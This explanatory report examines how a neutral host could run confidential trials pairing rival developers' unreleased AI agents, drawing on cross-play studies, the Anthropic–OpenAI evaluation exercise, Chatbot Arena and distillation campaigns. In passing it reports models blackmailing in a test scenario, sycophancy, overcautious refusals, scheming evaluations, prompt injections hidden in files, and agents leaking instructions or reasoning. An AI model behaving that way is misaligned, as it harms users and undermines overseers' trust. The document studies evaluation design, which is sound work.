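# Neutral hosts and confidentiality arrangements for testing rival developers' unreleased AI agents together

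## What is a cross-developer trial of unreleased agents, and why might it need a neutral host?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and instructions that let it carry out tasks over many steps. The model is usually a large language model, a program that its developer has trained on very large amounts of text until it can write and reason in ordinary language. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, surrounding software (the harness) carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans the next step. A further layer, the scaffold, supplies particular tools and memory.

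An agent is unreleased until both it and the model inside it are available to the public. Its developer may be keeping secret a new model in a familiar harness, or a new harness around a model that anyone can already use.

Developers normally test an unreleased agent alone or with their other agents. After release, it may interact with agents from rival companies, for instance when one firm's purchasing agent deals with another firm's sales agent. Such interactions are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations connect different agents on purpose, though consumers' agents have begun to appear as "users" of company services.

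In a cross-developer trial, two or more competing developers would have their agents work together on shared tasks before release. A neutral host runs the trial and does not compete with the developers who take part. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a trial between rivals' unreleased agents, so anyone designing one has to borrow from industries that already handle rivals' secret products, such as mobile phones and Wi-Fi equipment.

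### Alone, with copies, with strangers

An agent's score when it works alone is a poor guide to its score with a partner. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Collaboration Gap*, using mazes on a six-by-six grid. They made two partial maps of each maze, each hiding roughly half the squares, which together showed the whole maze. A model working alone received both maps. When two models worked together, each received one map, and they had to talk until they agreed on every move. Virtually all of the 32 models tested did measurably worse with an identical copy of themselves than alone. In one failed run, one copy of a model wrote coordinates as row then column and the other read them as column then row.

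Cross-play means running agents from different developers together on a shared task, whereas self-play uses copies of one agent. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used "cross-play" more narrowly, for pairs of agents from separate training runs of the same method.

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, each enter one agent. The agents form six cross-play pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD), and each agent also plays copies of itself as a baseline, which makes ten pairings. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so the host repeats every task. With 20 tasks and ten repeats, each pairing takes 200 runs and the whole trial takes 2,000. Many tasks have two different roles, such as buyer and seller, so "B buys from C" and "C buys from B" are separate tests. If all 20 tasks are like this, there are 16 pairings and the trial takes 3,200 runs.

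Here is an invented set of results for the ten-cell version. Each number is the percentage of 200 runs in which the two agents completed the task.

| Invented scores (%) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 91 | 86 | 84 | 88 |
| **B** | | 93 | 31 | 85 |
| **C** | | | 90 | 87 |
| **D** | | | | 92 |

All four agents do well with their own copies, and five of the six mixed pairs do nearly as well. The sixth, B with C, fails more than two-thirds of the time. In in-house tests, B's developer sees a score of 93 and C's developer sees 90.

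The gap is far too large for chance. If the runs are independent, the standard error on a score near 90 is about two points with 200 runs, but more than nine points on a single task with ten runs. A trial of this size could therefore give much stronger evidence that B and C fail together than evidence of which tasks cause the trouble. Averaging over roles can also hide differences, since a score of 31 might be 56 when B buys and 6 when C buys. This worry is realistic because Davidson and colleagues found that results in mixed pairs depended heavily on which model opened the conversation.

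### Why the bad pair stays hidden

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested something close to the B–C cell by having released language models play a tiny cooperative game. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, or she can quit for 1 point. A right guess by Bob earns the pair 10 points and a wrong guess loses them 10. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well if both players use the same one. Strangers can't know which one the other uses, so the sensible move is to remove the wall and take a certain 5 points.

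Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on means cat", so it did well when paired with itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean dog. Each model's written reasoning described its own choice as the natural one, although the prompt had told both to aim for a high cross-play score. Hayler and colleagues played only ten games per cell, so the averages are rough, but the reasoning makes the cause of the failure clear. Blame is hard to assign because either convention gets a perfect score in self-play and neither agent is broken.

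Self-play hides this kind of fault because copies tend to share their arbitrary habits. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by practising with themselves. Each training run settles at random on swerving left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Hu and colleagues measured the effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Their baseline agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same training method.

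Those Hanabi agents learned by trial and error, though, while language models learn from much of the same human text, and the evidence for them is much more mixed. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), which also uses Hanabi, teams that combined a stronger and a weaker language model scored between the two models' self-play results. In the negotiation experiments of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of different models often did better than pairs of the same model. When the two sides' goals clashed, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached 79.8% joint efficiency together, against 63.7% and 68.2% when each was paired with a copy of itself. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible.

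Copies of the same model don't always coordinate well either. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model that could not communicate usually beat the Nash baseline (the payoff when no player can gain by changing its own choice alone) in two-player games, but coordinated far less reliably in teams. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of about 75%, and relied on the light. So a real trial might well find no disastrous pairings, or find that mixed pairs do best. Nobody can tell from self-play results whether cross-play results will be better or worse, and that seems a better reason to run a trial than assuming that strangers always do worse.

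### What a developer can do alone

B's developer does not have C's unreleased agent, but it can test against substitutes, such as C's current public product. However, behaviour in these games changes between versions, and not in any steady direction. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol took the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 took it more often with more reasoning effort. Passing a test against C's existing agent is therefore weak evidence that B's agent would pass against C's next one.

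The developer can instead build stand-ins for other developers' agents. Reid and colleagues consider this option in their analysis of "federated" settings, where several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. They argue that some failures arise only when agents interact, so somebody has to test the agents together. No participant can do that alone, because it cannot inspect the design, settings or running state of the others' agents, and each organisation's logs stop at its own boundary. They call this problem the joint evaluation gap. A participant can simulate plausible counterparties, perhaps with copies of its own agent, but the result then depends strongly on its assumptions about how other people build agents. Reid and colleagues therefore rate simulation as less valid than joint testing.

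A stand-in would miss two of their failure types. The first is a difference in meaning. Two companies' agents may exchange a well-formed message with a field labelled "deadline", yet each act on a different idea of what the word commits it to. A stand-in from B's own staff will probably use B's idea. The second type is strategic. Deceptive bargaining, tacit price collusion and the exhaustion of a shared resource arise, on their account, only when the parties pursue genuinely different goals.

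Reid and colleagues list mandatory joint testing, in a shared sandbox that approximates real deployment, as a possible control. The requirement would come from an agreement among participants. Reid and colleagues do not propose a law, and they state that they prescribe no specific controls and make no policy recommendations. They base their case for joint testing on existing literature and did not run an experiment comparing simulated partners with real ones. They write mostly for organisations that deploy agents, such as retailers and insurers. Extending the argument to model developers and their unreleased products is an inference, though a fairly short step, since a rival's unreleased agent is about as opaque as a counterparty can be.

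In the sandbox that Reid and colleagues describe, the participants share the instrumentation and the results. Competitors with unannounced products are unlikely to accept that, so they may need a neutral host that can hold both agents and the full transcripts and pass on only what the developers have agreed to disclose.

### Doing without a host

Two developers could give each other access to their agents through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's over a network, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their models in 2025. This is quick and needs no new institution. But whoever runs the B–C test sees everything the other side's agent writes, chooses the tasks, and has a commercial interest in how the result looks. If the API exposes only the model, B's engineers must also guess at C's harness and scaffold, which brings back the stand-in problem. With four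 developers, testing every pair would take six private agreements, while a host would need only four, one with each developer. With ten developers, the figures are 45 and ten.

If testers wait until every developer has released its agent, no developer has to reveal secrets, and any university can run the tests. Every language-model experiment described above used models that researchers could already access. Waiting is defensible while agents from different companies seldom meet, but it means that faults can't be fixed before release. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent commits its owner to a deal with another company, the owner cannot undo it alone, because the other side may already have shipped the goods. Developers also never release in step. Each time B ships a new version, the results in four of the ten cells (BB, AB, BC and BD) become out of date, which is 800 of the 2,000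 runs.

Developers could also agree on a rule instead of testing their agents together. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short text telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions and added it to the prompts. With this text, the models consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. It also reduced failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less with agents that write their strategy as a program, and it made some agents so cautious that they stopped forming useful conventions during play. A shared rule looks worth having, but someone would still need to check that it works with the agents about to be released.

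### Who has a stake

Four parties have an interest in how a trial runs. The developers want to find the B–C failure before their customers do, while revealing as little as possible. They also hold most of the power, because the host has nothing to test without them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a September 2026 report by the American public broadcaster NPR, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, although the voluntary standard it follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A cross-developer trial would be even harder to schedule, because four such windows would have to overlap.

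A host that doesn't compete with the developers may still not be neutral, because it wants accurate results but also wants the developers to come back. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of companies' computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. The consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to work inside Anthropic, also has a business relationship with the company to promote the adoption of its AI tools.

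The funder may be one of the developers, a government or a charity, and it can influence which tasks the host runs and how often. The public will live with the agents but has the least say. It would want to know that B and C fail together, and on what kind of task, while both developers may prefer to keep this secret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results pick up more sources of variance as testing moves from a model to a system to several agents together. Even if the results were published, readers would therefore need the number of runs, the roles and the task list to interpret them.

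## What have rival developers already tested together?

As of October 2026, there is no public record of rival developers testing their unreleased agents together. A private trial could still have happened, since two companies that held one would have little reason to announce it. Each of the public precedents includes some parts of such a trial.

| Precedent | Who ran it | Did developers take part? | Unreleased models? | Did rivals' models work together? |
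|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–OpenAI exercise, 2025 | Each company tested the other | Yes | No | No |
| Government institutes' joint exercise on agents, 2025 | The institutes | No | None reported | No |
| Chatbot Arena, since 2023 | The website's operators | Yes | Some | No |
| Cross-play experiments, 2025–2026 | Researchers | Not as entrants | No | Yes |

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

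In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 run on the same tests for comparison. OpenAI (2025) published its results for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

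Both companies used the ordinary developer API, so they tested models rather than finished products such as ChatGPT. Each relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside its models and would have interfered with the other's tests. The tests did not include either company's newest work. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, after the testing had ended.

Anthropic's most labour-intensive test used a version of Claude Opus 4 as an "auditor" that invented a scenario, played the user, made up the results of tool calls and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model graded them, usually without information about which model it was grading. Rivals' models therefore exchanged many messages, but Claude was the examiner, and nobody scored the two models on a shared task. A test like this could show developer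 B how C's agent behaves under provocation, but not whether B's and C's agents can agree on a purchase.

Bowman and colleagues found o3 as well behaved as Anthropic's own models, or better, on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. But o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of transcripts, against less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate scenario that gave models a chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for those two models, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the other models.

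OpenAI tested whether the Claude models put a system's instructions above a user's, resisted attempts to get round their safety training, made up facts, or schemed against their instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on one test of keeping a password secret. On the factual tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. OpenAI ran these tests with web browsing off, and all the models do very well on them with browsing on. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated environments 100 times each and found almost no difference in scheming between the two companies' models.

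Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons, and their test set-ups justify the warning. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a harness built for Claude, which passed tool calls as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, which Bowman and colleagues blamed on their own set-up. OpenAI's automatic grader wrongly marked down the Claude models more often than OpenAI's. Other tests probably put the tester's own models at a disadvantage. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller models, and Anthropic had built the blackmail scenario around Claude's known faults. A neutral host would face the same difficulty if it wrote one harness for everybody, which is a good reason to let each developer bring its own.

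Access was also uneven: Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI quoted Opus 4's reasoning at length in its report. Developers in a trial would have to agree beforehand on how much of this reasoning the host may read, because it often explains a failure, as it did with the cat-and-dog game.

The companies exchanged results before publishing, to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, and released their reports together on 27 August, about seven weeks after testing ended. If the agent were unreleased, a delay that long could easily push publication past its launch. Bowman and colleagues thanked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an independent AI safety evaluator, for helping facilitate the exercise. Hobbhahn was the closest it had to a neutral party, though Apollo had also worked with OpenAI on its scheming tests.

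The two companies drew somewhat different lessons. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and wanted more standardized tooling, which it saw as a natural job for government institutes and similar evaluators. Bowman and colleagues stressed how much logistical work the tests took. They expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, and thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. This seems right for tests of a single model, but it doesn't help with cross-play, because B would still need access to C's agent even if C published all its tests.

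### The API withdrawal

Between the testing and the joint publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. This happened on 29 July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*, which relied on a report in WIRED. Anthropic said OpenAI had breached Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers to reverse-engineer the models or use them to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic also said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tool, Claude Code, ahead of the GPT-5 launch.

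OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access, OpenAI called the decision disappointing and described its testing as "industry standard". Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, The American Bazaar reported.

Whether a use was permitted depended on its purpose. Purpose is hard to check through an API, because a question that tests a rival's model for safety can look the same as one that helps to tune a competing product. The API's owner can also end the arrangement at will. If B and C gave each other access to unreleased agents under terms like these, a dispute over one engineer's prompts could stop the trial partway through. A host would reduce this risk by holding the access itself, so that B's engineers never query C's agent.

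### Government institutes test agents together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes, tested AI agents in its third joint exercise. It published the results to accompany a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. They replaced the models' names with letters, and each agent worked alone.

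Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its institute ran two agents on 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages, and the other institutes supplied people who could read the transcripts in those languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, while others hid a malicious instruction inside a file or web page. Model A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and Model B in about 23%, based on one run per model in each language.

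Two more models judged the transcripts. One disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans. A host that wants reliable results would therefore need people to read at least some transcripts, so more people would learn what the unreleased agents can do.

The UK institute led the cybersecurity tests, which it ran with Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office on two openly released models, E and F. The three testers agreed on a baseline: ten attempts per task, the same tools, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and the same temperature, a setting for how random the model's output is. They then varied one thing at a time. Doubling the token limit gave almost no extra successes, and neither rewording the prompt nor removing one tool had a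 significant effect. Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two letters, but its detailed analysis consistently points to E.)

For a cross-developer trial, the most useful results concern noise. On one of the two benchmarks, which had 79 tasks, Model E solved 39 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same with 45. One run per task would have recorded many of these as plain successes or failures. The uncertainty in the success rates shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Ten repeats per task, as in the invented trial of four developers, would have been ample here, but a pair of agents may need more because each can vary.

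Some failures weren't the agents' fault. A keyword search found signs of test environment problems, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of F's failed attempts on that benchmark and 13% of E's. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. In a trial, an error like that could be mistaken for a B–C failure. Self-play runs on the same task should expose such errors if they affect every agent equally, but the gap between E and F suggests that they may not. The host should therefore let both developers inspect the evidence before recording a failure against their pair.

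### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site scores each model from these votes using the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates a model's strength from its wins and losses and adjusts for the strength of its opponents. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names. It is the only one of these precedents with an outside host that accepts secret models from competitors.

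*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million votes and 243 models. It found 27 private variants from Meta on Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this interest and says that Cohere had complained to Arena about how rarely its model appeared.

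Their main objection was that a developer could test many variants, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. If a developer enters *N* identical models, each measured score includes some luck, so the highest score will on average be above the models' true strength. If the luck is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points, the best of two scores will be about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues' simulation shows the same effect, but the paper gives its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

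*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a test on the live site, in which two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. LMArena gave a better defence in Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, saying that developers don't choose which score to disclose and that only the released model's score goes on the public leaderboard. This would remove the bias if LMArena counted only votes cast after release, but not if it included votes from the private period.

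The other dispute was about how much of the site's data each developer received. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose learned parameters are published) shared 29.7%. To test whether the data gave developers an advantage, they trained a model on Arena conversations mixed with other material. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test set that resembles the site's prompts. LMArena replied that any developer may submit as many public and private variants as capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they develop more models.

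Developers with an equal right to submit can still get unequal information. Suppose developer A enters three variants in the four-developer trial and the others enter one each. A then takes part in nine cross-play pairings, and B, C and D take part in five each. If developers receive transcripts of their own agents' runs, A learns more about its rivals than any of them learns about the others. A cap on entries would limit this imbalance. Singh and colleagues recommended a cap of three variants at a time for Arena, and they also recommended publishing every score and allowing no retractions.

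Arena has since tightened some of its rules. LMArena began to log changes to its ranking methods publicly in September 2025. Under Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the unreleased model is identical to the one it will release. If the developer doesn't release the model within two weeks of the score's publication, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can test the public version. The developer must also give Arena access for at least 30 days. These rules address the 2025 study's concern that the model on the leaderboard might not be the one customers get. A cross-developer trial would need the same written confirmation, since a B–C result is worth little if B releases a different agent.

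Arena's two models answer the same prompt separately and never exchange messages. Because private variants from Meta and Google were on the site in the same months, some visitors may well have compared two unreleased rivals without knowing it. Those visitors could also read and copy everything they were shown. A code name hides who made a model but not how it behaves, and if an agent has new abilities, its behaviour may be what the developer wants to keep secret.

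### Released models that worked together

The cross-play experiments described earlier made models from rival companies cooperate, but the researchers chose the games, prompts and tools, so the results are about models running in a researcher's harness. In a joint test, a developer would also enter its own harness, with its own memory, tools and rules for when to stop and ask a human. Anthropic's trouble with OpenAI's tool calls suggests that the harness can cause failures by itself.

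These researchers also had no secrets to protect, so they could publish full transcripts and name both models when a pair failed. A host testing unreleased agents could not do this, and the hard part of its job would begin with working out what each transcript would reveal.

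## What could a developer give away by entering an unreleased agent?

A developer can lose secrets beyond those in the transcript of what two agents wrote to each other. The biggest is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies them can run the model without permission and retrain it to drop its safety behaviour. The weights probably stay valuable for a year or more, until newer models overtake them.

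Whether a trial puts an agent's weights at risk depends on where the agent runs. If B's agent runs on the host's computers, or on machines the host rents from a cloud provider, staff at either company might be able to copy its weights. B can avoid this by keeping the agent on its own servers and letting the host reach it through an API. But then B can store everything C's agent writes to B's agent, which wouldn't reach B's servers if both agents ran on the host's machines. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of a computer that its operator can't read, might protect both the weights and the messages.

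### Size, instructions and launch dates

Rivals can estimate a model's size from its speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and in the simplest set-up the chips read all the weights in use for each one. If the chips can together read 20 terabytes a second and the agent writes 50 tokens a second, each token uses at most 400 gigabytes of weights. This estimate is rough because outsiders seldom know how many chips are running, and some software produces several tokens per read. Price gives a similar hint, since bigger models generally cost more to run. The host can hide the speed from rivals by delivering messages at fixed intervals, such as once a minute, though its own staff and the cloud provider would still see it. After release, anyone can estimate the size by timing the public product and looking up its price.

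An agent's system instructions are the standing text that tells it how to behave and when to use its tools. Host staff who run the harness can read them. C's agent might also get them by asking, or B's agent might quote them unprompted. The instructions can be short enough for one message to reveal all of them, so capping the number of messages hardly helps. Developers can reuse instructions and tool designs from one version to the next, so a leak can stay useful to a rival after the launch. B can filter its agent's outgoing messages for long passages copied from the instructions, but a paraphrase would get through.

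Entering a trial also reveals that a product exists and is probably close to launch. Rivals can work this out from indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company detected a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax to copy Claude's abilities before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. In a trial with four developers, code names wouldn't hide much from the other three. Holding rounds on a fixed calendar, open to both new and existing agents, would at least mean that an entry wasn't a sure sign of a launch.

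C's developer will also learn how well B's agent performed alongside its own. It might copy a feature, launch its own agent sooner or aim its advertising at a fault. A rival can use what it learned about a weakness until B fixes it, even after the release has made the agent's abilities public.

### The rival's agent has to read the messages

Cross-play sends an unreleased model's text to a competitor's agent, whereas tests by METR or SecureBio send it to people who don't build competing models. Developer B's agent can encrypt its messages in transit, but no technique can hide them from developer C's agent and still leave a meaningful test, because C's agent needs the plain text to reply. The host could reword each message first, but that might cause or repair the failure the trial is meant to find, such as two agents interpreting "deadline" differently.

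The host can limit logging, later use of the text, and how much of it each side sees. To limit logging, it can run both agents on machines with no outside connection and wipe their memory after each run. C's engineers will still need to see some of the text to fix anything. In the invented trial, B and C fail in 138 of their 200 runs, and the host could show each side only ten of those.

Later use is harder to control, because a contract can forbid C's developer to train on the messages but B would struggle to detect a breach. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) investigated a partial technical defence in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They rewrote a model's reasoning to make it less useful for training another model, or to add a watermark that could later serve as evidence of copying. This suits private reasoning better than messages, because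 a partner agent acts on the messages, so changing them could change the test result.

### What distillation copies

The main worry about later use is distillation, in which a developer sends prompts to a "teacher" model, collects its answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the developer can collect and how much computing power it has. A developer can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

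The host chooses the tasks in a trial, so C can't freely choose the prompts, but C could instruct its agent to steer the conversation through the messages it writes. Asking a model to criticise and improve a piece of reasoning is one of the distillation methods listed by the Frontier Model Forum, which notes that all these methods also have innocent uses. An agent that asks its partner to check a plan and explain the mistakes is cooperating well, but it is also collecting training material, and the host would find it very hard to tell cooperation from distillation.

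Developers are especially protective of a model's private reasoning, the working it does before it answers. The partner doesn't need this, so the host can withhold it, but the protection is limited because the visible text is also useful for training. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's coding and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy was given the exact reasoning, and the other was given what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only at the highest level of computing power tested, and the other copy did better at lower levels.

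A partner might also coax an agent into repeating its reasoning in an ordinary message. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, reports tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran these tests itself, so they aren't independent evidence, but the 54% rate is a reason for caution in a trial, because an unreleased agent may arrive before its developer has finished its defences.

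### How much text would 2,000 runs expose?

Suppose each agent sends 20 messages of 500 tokens (about 375 words) per run and writes ten times as much in private reasoning and tool calls. All three numbers are guesses, and real agents will vary widely. B and C meet in 200 of the 2,000 runs, so C's agent receives 4,000 messages from B's agent. Those messages total 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, roughly the length of 15 long novels.

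The distillation campaigns Anthropic has reported were far larger. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic described more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) added campaigns from seven Chinese developers, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the volumes for several of them. The last column compares each campaign with the 4,000 messages, counting an exchange as one prompt and one reply.

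| Accused company | When | Reported exchanges | Size relative to 4,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 38 times |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 850 times |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | 3,250 times |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 3,000 times |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,750 times |
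| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | 38,000 times |

At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's campaign collected 4,000 about every two minutes. Even if each agent sent ten times as many messages, and A, C and D pooled everything they received from B's agent, they would have 120,000 messages, which is still fewer than in DeepSeek's smaller campaign.

The accusers made these counts themselves. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for controls on chip exports, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies have also been accused of training on other people's data without permission. Attribution can also be weak. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence when it linked people associated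 with Moonshot to a campaign against its models. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

Even if the counts are right, they show only that a trial would be a poor way to copy a whole model, not how little text would help a rival. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The campaign that OpenAI linked to Moonshot peaked at 16,000 requests over two days in July, only four times the 4,000 messages. However, that campaign sought private reasoning, and OpenAI said the attempts did not necessarily succeed. A person reading a few hundred messages could also pick up a clever bargaining method without training anything.

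Text from an unreleased agent is also scarcer than text from a public one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Entering such a model in a trial would give rivals limited access to it. But the scarcity lasts only until release, when a rival can collect far more text from the public product, even if the terms of service forbid it.

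The host's archive is more valuable than what any single rival receives. Under the same assumptions, it would hold 40 million tokens of messages and 400 million tokens of reasoning and tool calls, or 110 million tokens for each developer's agent. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests very roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, each agent's share of the archive would equal about 110,000 exchanges, not far short of DeepSeek's smaller campaign. Intermediaries have leaked this kind of material before. Anthropic says that services reselling access to its models often save users' conversations without their knowledge, and that rival developers buy them. A host would therefore be wise to collect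 private reasoning only when a failure can't be explained without it, and to delete everything on a fixed date.

### Failures found before release

A trial may also find that an agent is unsafe. Suppose B's agent gives a customer's bank details to C's agent in 12 of their 200 runs. Before the trial, B's developer could honestly say that it didn't know about the fault. Now there is a written record, and the host and C's developer may both have copies. Delaying the launch would lose B's developer sales, but if it launches anyway and a customer loses money, the customer's lawyers will want that record, because it is generally easier to hold a company responsible for a fault it knew about. The details would vary by country, and this reasoning is based on product disputes in general, since no cross-developer trial has yet produced such a case.

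C's developer may also learn from the transcript how to exploit a fault in B's agent. If a certain message makes the agent obey a stranger, the same message will probably work on every copy until B fixes the problem.

A developer that considers these risks may choose not to enter because it would rather not know about its agent's faults. The host can make entering less risky by giving each developer time to fix a fault and repeat the runs before the host records a final result. If the developer released the agent without fixing a dangerous fault, the host would find it much harder to justify keeping quiet.

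### The host's own secrets

The host's test tasks are also secret, but an agent has to read a task to do it. In the four-developer trial, each agent sees each task in 40 runs. If the agents run on their developers' servers, the text of the tasks can end up in the developers' logs. A developer could then train its next agent on those 20 tasks and raise its score without making it a better partner. This could happen by accident if the logs feed into training data. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena conversations, training on similar material roughly doubled the model's win rate.

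The tasks are also valuable in themselves. According to Anthropic, some distillation campaigns aim to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A well-made two-agent task with reliable scoring would be useful to any entrant.

The host could write 20 new tasks for every round, but then it couldn't tell whether a change in scores came from the agents or from the tasks. It could instead use 15 new tasks and repeat five from the previous round so that scores could be compared between rounds, retiring those five after two or three rounds. Developers could use separate practice tasks to check that their harnesses work. The host would have to keep writing new tasks for as long as it ran the trials.

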